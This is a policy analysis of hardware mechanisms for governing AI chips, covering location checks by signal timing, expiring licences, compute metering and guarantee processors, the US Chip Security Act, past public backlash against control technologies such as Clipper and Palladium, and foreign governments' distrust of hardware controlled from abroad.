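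The 200 km figure applies to ordinary fibre. Radio signals through air or space travel nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would assume only that a chip replying within 10 milliseconds is within 1,500 km. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would still rule out China, since even the southern island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not, because Shenzhen is less than 900 km away and a chip there could in principle reply in time. The verifier would need a much shorter limit, and probably a server very close to the data centre.

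With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where they overlap. Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A signal covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, and even small variations in network delay can exceed that. This accuracy is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to tell Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, or one data centre from the one next door.

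*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found that software alone could verify a chip's location in the near future, and fairly cheaply. Ansari reports its estimate as less than $1 million to set up and maintain several dozen servers over several years. IAPS accepts that locating chips by timing is much less precise than GPS but prefers it because GPS is easier to fake. It also recommends a central registry of chips, so that export officials can compare a chip's location with where it is supposed to be.

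### Five ways to find a chip

CSET published its own assessment in October 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote it, explained the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The team compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation here covers GPS, the timing method and a technique that infers a chip's position from the networks it connects to. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

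Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET nevertheless recommends that BIS start by letting companies choose any method that meets the criteria, which leaves room for the other methods to improve.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what the two surviving methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find in each. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. Each scenario is a different combination of assumptions, so the large number mostly shows how widely the team varied its inputs. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on any particular guess about, say, costs, but it does depend on the model being roughly right about how smugglers behave. A method that finds more chips per dollar could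 also still miss most of them.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the winning method has "serious limitations". Location checks give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading them, but Feldgoise considers the size of any deterrent effect unknowable. CSET still wants physical inspections to follow up the leads, so at best the method helps inspectors reach the right warehouse sooner.

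It is unclear where Fleet Intelligence would fall in CSET's scheme. It began as an inventory tool, a category CSET found insufficiently secure, but according to EconoTimes it also uses signal delay. Its value as evidence probably depends on how much weight Nvidia gives each method.

### Licences that run out

A location check, like measured boot, only produces a report. An expiring licence is closer to Secure Boot because the chip enforces the rule itself.

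Ansari summarises a detailed design by Petrie in which each chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling circuitry that the chip can't work without. A block holds an allowance of computation, which falls as the chip runs. To renew it, the block generates a random number, the licensing authority signs it, and the block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the chip. An old licence can't be reused because it contains the wrong number. If the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off the circuitry it controls and the chip stops working.

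Each block of circuitry needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Spreading the blocks over the chip prevents an attacker from defeating the scheme at a single point, but it also leaves every block physically exposed, without a protective casing.

RAND, a US research organisation, has described a milder version in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells customers access to features already present in their processors. Intel On Demand is the commercial precedent for expiring licences, but customers accept it because they are paying for something extra, whereas under an export licence they would be paying to keep what they had already bought.

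Licences can also be combined with location checks. In what IAPS calls "region locking", a chip stops working if it can't show that it is in a permitted place. This removes the delay between detecting a stolen chip and disabling it, but it also makes false alarms more harmful. If a data centre loses its connection to the timing server, the exporter may call when only location checks are in place, whereas region locking could shut down the centre's chips. An outage at the licensing authority could also stop honest owners' chips in many countries at once.

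Ansari rates licensing built on today's commercial attestation as near-term, but thinks a version that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips still requires research and development. Sastry and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, are more doubtful and call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". Ansari also considers remote disablement politically speculative, because many states would not accept an off-switch under foreign control.

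### Counting operations

Metering means having the chip count the operations it performs. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations relies on such a count, but regulators have to rely on the figure the developer reports. A meter in the chip could provide an independent count.

The count on any one chip says very little, though. Suppose a chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100. Reaching the EU threshold takes

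$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds}$$

of chip time, or almost 800 years on a single chip. A developer with 10,000 chips needs about 29 days. At the end of the month each chip's meter would read $10^{21}$, exactly as it would if 10,000 unrelated customers had rented one chip each. A regulator therefore has to find out which chips worked on the same model and add up their readings without counting anything twice. Some researchers have proposed a simple cap that halts a chip once it reaches a set total, but a cap has the same problem unless it applies to the group of chips as a whole.

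The cheapest approach is to adapt the H100's existing counters. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined adversary, because firmware can access the counters, but suitable for domestic rules where the cloud provider cooperates. Petrie's security blocks would do better, since their allowances are already a kind of meter. For international agreements, Ansari recommends a separate, enclosed processor.

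Metering as a whole is rated "requires R&D". Barnett and colleagues, another group in Ansari's survey, say on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" because no working prototypes exist. Some of the law's problems would remain even with a perfect meter, because a developer could still improve an existing model with a training run that stays below the threshold, or shift computation from training to everyday use.

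### A guard beside the chip

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts a smaller processor next to the AI chip, inside the same tamper-resistant enclosure. This "guarantee processor" monitors every instruction and all data going into and out of the AI chip. It can record what happens, produce signed statements about it, and block instructions that break a rule.

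"Flexible" refers to the rules, which the processor's operators could change by updating its software. The processor could count operations across many chips without double-counting, or keep hashes of the training data so that a developer could later prove which data it had used. It could also help a developer prove that a chip wasn't used for an undeclared training run, by accounting for all of the chip's computation. Proposals for flexHEG also include expiring licences, possibly ones that need the approval of several governments.

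If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the processor wipes its secrets and may permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The designers recommend open-source security components so that outsiders can inspect how the processor works. This might help a foreign government trust the design, but the government would still have to trust the factory to follow it.

Ansari notes two weaknesses. The first is that an attacker only has to defeat one processor to defeat everything, although one enclosed processor is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks. The second is that all traffic to and from the AI chip has to pass through the processor, which could slow the chip down. Nobody has published by how much. The designers, Petrie and colleagues, are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of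 the rules. They say strong physical protection could take several years.

### How long it would take

Ansari rates readiness on four levels. "Currently deployable" means a functional prototype or production system exists, and "near-term" means only engineering remains. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers ideas without a clear route to one.

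| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location checks by timing, in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Licences built on existing attestation | Near-term |
| Licences that withstand a hostile government | Requires R&D |
| Metering of computation | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor (flexHEG) | Requires R&D |
| Limits on data links between chips | Speculative |
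| Approval by several parties before a training run | Speculative |

Ansari based these ratings on published literature rather than tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The first rating, for software location checks, is already out of date if Fleet Intelligence uses signal delay to locate chips, as EconoTimes reports. That would make it a production system, which by Ansari's definition moves these checks up a level, at least for owners who cooperate. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several export checks that could be in place in about a year.

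Controls that need new circuitry are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take a leading chip company 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If a company had started in April 2026, enough of the chips would be in use between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. At least half of that time is spent waiting for new chips to replace old ones, and better engineering can't shorten that wait much.

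For the next few years, governments that want to use hardware to govern AI will have to rely mostly on features that chipmakers designed for paying customers. The main US proposal now takes roughly this approach.

### The Chip Security Act

The case for legislation began with *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, which argued that export controls on AI chips are hard to target well and that technology on the chips could help. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, proposed rules to track exported chips and to stop any chip without a proper export licence from booting. The boot restriction would have been an off-switch like the ones described above.

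The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced the same month, focused on tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the Act would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These might include export certificates, regular location checks through a server, and software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Later text disclaims kill switches, so the Act is not meant to introduce Foster's block on booting indirectly.

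How intrusive the Act would be depends a good deal on who would see the location data. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says companies would hold the data and tell the authorities only about credible evidence of a problem, with no live feed to the government. The company would therefore be the verifier, and the government would depend on what the company chose to pass on. CAIS Action Fund was describing an earlier text of the Act, but Nvidia's plan to have cloud providers verify their chips' locations for BIS audits takes a similar approach.

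The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of chip security, which covers mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware as well as physical ones, such as periodic audits where the chips are meant to be. Any one of roughly four options would be enough, and the Commerce Department would decide which. If it chose audits, an exporter could comply without using any of the chip's security features.

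The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the Act becomes law to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. This wording rules out the guarantee processor and almost everything else that needs a new chip, which in practice leaves inspections, paperwork and whatever current chips can do with new software.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the audits are described only as periodic, so an owner might get advance notice and move things before the inspector arrives. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming at short notice. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them after the 2025 version. The first objection seems stronger, although Commerce could address it with stricter rules, since the definition allows surprise visits.

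The feasibility of tracking has been disputed. The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster, now a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster's account is thin evidence by itself, but the interview appeared in mid-November, and before the end of the month Nvidia had announced its own tracking requirement and said that the software was running on more than 100,000 GPUs. That makes it hard to maintain that locating a cooperative customer's chips is infeasible, though how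 well tracking works against an owner who is trying to hide them remains an open question.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House approved its version on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Accounts from November differ on how settled the Chip Security Act's place in the bill was. On 13 November, R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) treated the defence bill as the Act's current path to implementation and objected that this route was inhibiting debate. The same day, Newsroom America described the Act as one of three chip-security bills that the Senate was still considering adding. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations were continuing and that the final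 text was due in December.

The most recent change came on 3 December, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. Members of the committee want the bills in the year-end defence package, and the Chip Security Act is very probably one of them. Scott had not publicly supported the bills before, so his endorsement improved the Act's chances, but the Act was not yet law. If it passes with the March wording and the President signs it in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to decide whether exporters must time their chips' replies or may send someone to count the chips instead.

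## Public backlash: what set it off and what it changed

Protests defeated several well-known technical controls, but most of those came back in a narrower form, and some stricter ones met hardly any protest. Opponents of the Chip Security Act point to the defeats, arguing that the public has rejected this kind of control before. Nvidia's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a warning. The argument assumes that control functions provoke a backlash and that the backlash stops them.

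### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones that the National Security Agency had designed. It encrypted calls well, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. The encryption method was secret, so outsiders had to take its quality on trust.

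The announcement alone set off the protest, even though nobody had to buy a Clipper phone. Civil-liberties groups, cryptographers and much of the computer industry opposed Clipper, as did 80% of respondents in a 1994 Time/CNN poll. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while making police access useless. In its statement, Nvidia says Clipper's flaws could let malicious parties tamper with the software. That isn't quite right, because Blaze's method let users escape the control and did not expose anyone's calls.

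The government backed down slowly. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told Congress that the administration would look for a different scheme for computer networks, with a published encryption method. In 1995 and 1996 it offered to relax export limits on strong encryption for companies that built in a way to recover the keys. Those offers failed too, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits. Few people outside government had bought Clipper phones, so weak sales probably hurt Clipper as much as the protests did.

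In October 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required phone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks and offered them $500 million towards the cost. The House approved it by voice vote. Customers had no new chip to boycott, and the law is still in force.

### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III processor would carry a unique number that software could read. Intel said this would make online shopping safer and help companies track their machines. Privacy groups objected that the number could also be used to follow one person from website to website. They called for a boycott and turned the "Intel Inside" logo into "Big Brother Inside".

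Within days Intel promised to ship the processors with the serial number switched off. A German computer magazine then showed that software could switch it back on without the owner's knowledge. In April 2000 Intel said that its next generation of processors would not include it.

Intel's retreat on the serial number is probably the clearest win for public protest. But Intel had little to lose by giving way, since the number did almost nothing for ordinary owners and customers could buy from AMD instead. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher and leading critic of trusted computing, doubts that Intel gave up the larger plan. *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) describes an Intel programme from the mid-1990s to put the functions of the later TPM inside the main processor by 2000, with the serial number as a first step. In his view, the public reaction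 made Intel pause and form an alliance with Microsoft and others to "seek safety in numbers".

The alliance began in 1999, which fits Anderson's account, but he is inferring the motive. The TPM's endorsement key is as unique as the serial number was, but the chip uses separate identity keys for its reports, which makes it harder to follow an owner from one verifier to the next. If the serial-number protest encouraged that design, the protesters won some lasting privacy as well as a delay.

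### Palladium and the Hollings bill

In June 2002, Microsoft revealed Palladium, a plan to give Windows an area where programs could run isolated from the rest of the system, with a TPM to attest to them. Microsoft said it would help against viruses and spam. Anderson answered that it would fix neither, and that the original motive was DRM. He quotes Bill Gates as saying "We came at this thinking about music", though Gates added that email and documents had come to look more interesting.

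Microsoft renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in early 2003. In 2004 it said it was reworking the design because customers didn't want to rewrite their programs to benefit from it. By the time Windows Vista came out, little was left except BitLocker and the start-up check it relies on. Public criticism had hurt the project, but a design that needed new versions of existing programs might well have failed even without that criticism.

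A sealed-off area returned in Windows 10 in 2015, when Microsoft offered it to companies to protect login secrets from hackers who had already taken over the operating system. Few people objected. Anderson had also warned that by 2008 the consequences of turning trusted computing off might be "simply intolerable", because the chip would withhold the keys that programs needed. In 2008, an owner who turned off the TPM lost little besides disk encryption. In 2025, Activision's players began to face something like the choice Anderson had described.

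In March 2002, Senator Ernest "Fritz" Hollings introduced a bill that would have banned the sale of digital devices without approved copy protection. Manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on a standard. If they failed, the government would have written one. Critics nicknamed the TPM the "Fritz chip" after him.

The large film studios supported the bill, while consumer groups and most of the computer industry fought it. Intel opposed it, even though it was helping to develop trusted computing, because it objected to the government choosing the technology. The bill died without a vote. In 2003 the US communications regulator adopted a narrower rule for digital television receivers, which a court struck down in 2005, shortly before it was due to take effect. The studios continued to get much of what they wanted through the licences that player makers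 sign.

### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 several Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a form of attestation for web browsers. A website would request proof that the browser was running on an unaltered device, and an outside party, such as Google's Android service, would sign that proof. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, advertising fraud and cheating in games.

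They had anticipated Schoen's worry that verifiers would turn away anyone without proof. One idea in the proposal was to have browsers withhold the proof at random on a small share of visits. If that share were 5%, a site with ten million visitors that demanded proof would turn away 500,000 people whose browsers were acceptable, giving it a good reason not to demand proof. But the browser maker could later lower the share to zero.

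Web developers noticed the proposal in July and protested loudly. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, formally opposed it, and the makers of the smaller browsers Brave and Vivaldi also opposed it. In November 2023 Google withdrew the proposal, citing the feedback, and said it would work on a narrower version for media players inside Android apps.

Apple had introduced something similar a year earlier with hardly any protest. Its Private Access Tokens let a website confirm that a visitor is using a genuine Apple device. Apple presented them as a way to skip the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Apple also had a much smaller share of web browsing than Google, whose Chrome browser could have made attestation normal across the web.

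### Locks that few people fought

Game consoles have blocked unapproved games since the 1980s. Anderson points out that Sony's PlayStation 2 also checked whether its memory cartridges came from Sony, and that some phone makers did the same with batteries. Since Apple opened its App Store in 2008, ordinary iPhone owners in most countries have been able to install only apps Apple has approved. None of these products let owners turn the restrictions off, and people bought hundreds of millions of them. The largest concession came in 2024, when competition law led Apple to accept other app stores in the European Union.

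Sony did anger its customers in 2010, when a software update removed the option to install Linux that the PlayStation 3 had gone on sale with. Owners sued, and Sony eventually paid to settle. Customers had willingly bought a locked console, but they had not agreed to let Sony add restrictions after the sale.

| Control | What owners were used to | Off switch? | What the owner gained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
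| Clipper | Encryption with no government key | Optional from the start | Strong encryption, also available elsewhere | Abandoned |
| Pentium III number | Processors without a readable number | Yes, after protests | Very little | Dropped in the next generation |
| Palladium | PCs that ran any program | Promised | Little until developers rewrote their programs | Mostly unreleased |
| Hollings bill | Devices that copied freely | No | Possibly more films online | Died without a vote |
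| Web Environment Integrity | Websites that couldn't check the device | Partial | Fewer puzzles and bots | Withdrawn, then narrowed |
| Consoles | Locked consoles | No | Affordable hardware and popular games | Still standard |
| iPhone | Phones with few outside apps | No | A large choice of vetted apps | Still standard, looser in the EU |

An off switch does not explain why some controls succeeded and others failed. Most of the failed controls had one, or their makers had promised one, while consoles and iPhones succeeded without one. One reason may be that companies tend to offer an off switch when they already expect trouble. Another is that owners may lose too much by using it.

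Benefit to the buyer and the timing of the control explain the backlash better. People accepted strict locks on products that they wanted and that had been locked from the start. They resisted when a company or government added a control to something open and gave them little in return. Visibility matters too, but mainly because people can't protest against something they haven't noticed. Phone customers never saw the wiretapping equipment, and the TPM spread for years with little notice while it did almost nothing to its owners.

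Seven cases can't prove much, especially since five of them are famous because people protested. The controls that failed also had powerful opponents or depended on companies that refused to help. Public anger may stop a control only when someone powerful already has a commercial reason to oppose it.

### Does the Clipper comparison fit AI chips?

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes Nvidia's August 2025 statement as a response to Chinese officials' questions about the security of its chips. In the statement, Nvidia rejects any built-in kill switch or backdoor because attackers could find and use it too. It compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. Nvidia does not object to monitoring software that customers know about and consent to.

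Clipper is a fair comparison for a kill switch. Both would give a few parties power over many devices, and anyone who stole the right keys might gain the same power. A location check is less dangerous, because someone who broke into the timing servers might learn roughly where the chips are but could not use the checks to shut the chips down.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, makes a similar distinction in *The Chip Security Act*. It says that Clipper was a classified government programme that needed new hardware, while location checks by timing need only a software update, could not read anyone's data, and would be run openly by companies.

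The point about data is the strongest, at least while the law covers only location. But in March 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, warned in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the latest text also raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what chips are computing. If Commerce required such checks, the comparison with Clipper would be much harder to dismiss.

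Using a software update avoids years of redesign, but it also lets someone add the control to chips that customers already own, as Sony did with the PlayStation 3. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the chip's owner would control the software, but an owner who must run it to meet a legal requirement has little control over it.

### Feasibility, cost and trust

In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the group's president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates" for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". His objection doesn't cover audits, which the bill would also let Commerce accept. Bill Foster's account of what Nvidia told him in private undercuts Neuffer's claim about on-chip mechanisms. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and that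 much of it was already in Nvidia's chips.

Trade groups also wanted proof that tracking works at global scale before Congress required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this demand a trap, since nobody can prove that tracking works at that scale without deploying it. That criticism is a little unfair, because a company can deploy tracking voluntarily first, as Nvidia did with Fleet Intelligence.

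Cost is also a minor obstacle. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new timing servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is well above the IAPS figure Ansari cites, but still small for this industry. In one March 2026 case, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

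A better objection is that a chip's location may not reveal who is using it. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) points out that a chip in a Singapore server could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Timing can't distinguish between these users. In November 2026 BIS addressed part of this problem separately by requiring a licence for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

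ITI accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would undermine trust in American chips by making them look like instruments of the US government, and would help Chinese rivals sell theirs as "tracking-free". Intel took a similar position on the Hollings bill, arguing that a technology acceptable as a product became unacceptable when the law required it. Whether foreign buyers would react as ITI expects depends on how they see the United States as well as on what the chips do.

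Supporters reply that tracking would increase sales, because officials could approve exports they would otherwise block. Six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments made this argument to congressional leaders in June 2026. NBC News notes that these companies would probably profit from the requirement. One of them, GeoComply, already checks locations for Amazon Prime Video and the BBC so that their services reach only approved regions. It had made its case for tracking in February in *The Chip Security Act* (2026), written with ASF.

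Civil-liberties groups led the fights over Clipper and the Pentium number but seem to have had little part in this one. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) calls the design and enforcement of AI-chip controls "conceptually very similar" to DRM, but mostly questions whether they would work. Muffett, in *Chips Security Act gains industry support*, is angrier and sees an opening for attacks like Salt Typhoon, in which hackers whom US officials link to China broke into American phone companies and reportedly reached their wiretapping systems. If they did, the law that passed quietly in 1994 had created the kind of weakness Clipper's critics feared.

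### A few large customers instead of millions of small ones

The public has little direct reason to protest, since hardly anyone owns a data-centre chip. CSIS notes that an early draft of the Act explicitly excluded consumer hardware. Whatever the reason, that was politically sensible. Nvidia also sells graphics cards to gamers, and a location check on home PCs would probably have set off a protest much like the one in 1999.

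The companies that buy AI chips can lobby, but they don't agree with each other. In early September 2026, the tech group ITI asked Congress to remove the Chip Security Act and two other export bills from the annual defence bill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and supports all three bills, left the group in response (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*). Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it stands to gain if they get fewer chips. ITI said the rest of its members broadly agreed that the bills should not advance. Many of those members both buy chips and sell technology abroad, so it is hard to tell whether they objected as customers or as exporters.

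Smaller cloud companies are in a weaker position. Nvidia now requires neoclouds to hand over customer lists before it allocates any chips, and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. A company that accepts those terms to get scarce chips is unlikely to give them up over a location check. People who disliked the Pentium number or Google's proposal could switch to an AMD processor or Firefox. Until neoclouds have an alternative that is nearly as good, most will probably complain in private and install the software.

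Industry opposition has changed the bill but not stopped it. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original text, which gave Commerce 180 days to impose location checks. The House committee's version, which passed 42–0, roughly doubled that time and accepted physical audits. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the bill in the defence bill and needed only Senator Tim Scott's approval.

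Nvidia's position has moved a long way. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On 30 November 2026 the company announced its tracking rule for neoclouds and a new compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Three days later Huang told a Senate hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The new rule adds no kill switch, so it doesn't contradict the August 2025 statement outright. But that statement defended "optional software features, controlled by the user", and the rule makes the tracking software mandatory for neoclouds.

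The kill switch may also return. The Act left out Foster's block on booting, but in November 2026 Foster said that a stricter bill would follow in the new year, according to Newsroom America. That bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip could not connect until someone had verified the licence.

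## Foreign governments' distrust of hardware controlled abroad

If an advanced GPU needs an American licence to run, any government that depends on such GPUs has to consider what happens if the US government refuses one. Anderson raised this worry about PCs at a trusted computing symposium in Berlin in 2003. He imagined a future President Clinton with two red buttons on her desk, one that launches missiles at China and another that "turns off all the PCs in China", and asked which the Chinese would fear more. A heckler asked about the button for Europe's PCs. Anderson admitted that the scenario was an exaggeration, but only a slight one.

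### What the button would consist of

No PC had a remote off switch, and the TPM is too passive to provide one. The signing authority would hold that power. If a machine starts only signed software, the authority can revoke a signature the machine needs or stop issuing new ones. Revocation is quick, but the order has to reach the machine, and a PC's owner can disconnect the PC from the network or switch off Secure Boot. Refusing new signatures is slower but harder to escape, because security holes stay open and any licence with an expiry date eventually runs out.

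The foreign government is dependent even if nobody ever uses this power. Anderson pointed out that it could hardly move all its computers from Windows to Linux during an international crisis, so it would have to prepare years ahead. A promise from the signing authority would help only a little, because a later US government could order the company to break it. Anderson also described a milder use. If many people in China shared one pirated copy of Microsoft Office, trusted PCs everywhere else could refuse to open files made with it.

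A simple comparison captures the buyer's choice. Suppose a foreign machine is worth $V$ more per year than a domestic one, a sudden cut-off would cost $C$, and the chance of a cut-off in any year is $p$. The foreign machine is the better choice as long as

$$V > pC.$$

If $V$ is 10 and $C$ is 200, that holds while the chance is below 5% a year. Some domestic machines reduce $C$, because the buyer can fall back on them. So a government can sensibly distrust a foreign supplier, keep buying from it and pay for a domestic rival at the same time, which is roughly what China has done.

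### China's own module and the Windows 8 exclusion

In 2007 China's State Cryptography Administration published a specification for the Trusted Cryptography Module, which does much the same job as a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms. Rules from 1999 already stopped companies from selling foreign encryption products in China without approval, so PC makers often sold models there with the TPM missing or switched off. The Chinese module reduced the country's dependence on foreign chipmakers and cryptography, but not on Windows.

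The two standards later moved closer together. TPM 2.0 can use the Chinese algorithms, so a Chinese company such as Nationz can follow the international specification and still use Chinese cryptography.

In May 2014 the Chinese government excluded Windows 8 from its purchases of new computers. The order appeared in a notice about energy-saving products and gave no reason, according to *剖析中央禁裝Windows 8*, an analysis by Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK. Businesses and individuals could still buy Windows 8 (TechRadar, *Chinese government bans Windows 8*), but the government was China's biggest software buyer (Associated Press, *China rules out Windows 8 for government computers*, 2014). Microsoft had just ended support for Windows XP, which most Chinese PCs still ran, and wanted those users to move to Windows 8.

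Xinhua (2014), the state news agency, quoted the computer scientist Ni Guangnan, who feared that the antivirus software built into Windows 8 could be used to monitor officials as it scanned their files. That risk doesn't depend on a TPM. RTHK links the decision to Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance the year before. It also recalls Microsoft's "black screen" campaign of October 2008, which turned the desktop background black every hour on Chinese PCs that failed a piracy check. Owners could change it back, so the campaign did no real damage, but it showed that an American company could remotely alter PCs in China.

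Microsoft eventually gave up some control. In 2017 it announced a version of Windows 10 for the Chinese government, developed with a state-owned company, that let officials manage updates and use their own encryption. Even so, in 2019 Beijing reportedly told government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years.

### Germany's complaint about TPM 2.0

America's allies were also worried. German members of parliament had questioned their government about the TPM and Palladium by April 2003 (Bundestag's *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium* (2003)). In August 2013, weeks after the first Snowden leaks, the newspaper Zeit Online quoted internal papers from the economics ministry. According to Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013), the papers called this form of trusted computing unacceptable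 for federal offices and critical infrastructure.

Some news reports said that Germany had warned against Windows 8. The BSI, Germany's information security office, denied this in a statement, which *Germany Has Its Own Snowden?* (Trent, 2013) reproduces in translation. The BSI said that Windows 8 with a TPM could make people safer if they preferred to leave security to the manufacturer, but that it also meant losing some control over the operating system and the hardware. It said that a mistake by the manufacturer, the software company or even the owner could stop a PC from working, perhaps permanently, and that outsiders might exploit the same mechanisms for sabotage. The BSI wanted owners to choose whether to turn the technology on, and to be able to turn it off later and install other operating systems.

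Reuters' *Windows 8 PCs vulnerable to cyber threats, warns German agency* (2013) noted that the statement didn't explain exactly how owners would lose control. Still, the statement's point about mistakes strengthens Anderson's argument, because a foreign company could shut down a ministry's PCs by accident.

Microsoft replied that manufacturers could sell PCs with the TPM turned off. That answer held until 2021, when Windows 11 began requiring the chip. The BSI later urged Windows 10 users to upgrade or switch to another operating system because theirs was becoming insecure, according to heise online's *BSI warns*. Berlin's administration was far behind in moving to Windows 11, so it was still using Windows more than a decade after the complaint.

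### The H20 affair

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, making it slow enough to satisfy US export rules. The Trump administration effectively banned it in April 2025, then reversed that decision in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" (CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

The public evidence was thin. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light, that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking, and that unnamed American AI experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It didn't identify a flaw, a test or an incident. Congress had not passed the proposed tracking law, the Chip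 Security Act.

Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor, and no public finding of one appears to have followed. The regulator had asked Nvidia for supporting documents, but no document can prove that a closed chip has no hidden function. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, so presumably only Nvidia can sign its firmware. If so, Chinese owners depended on a foreign company to sign firmware whether or not the chip had a backdoor.

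Beijing also had other reasons to discourage purchases. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had recommended Chinese chips and operating systems for sensitive work. US officials had called the H20 outdated and suggested that selling it would hold back Huawei, which gave the Chinese government little reason to want it. The American debate about tracking gave the regulator a public justification before any tracking law existed.

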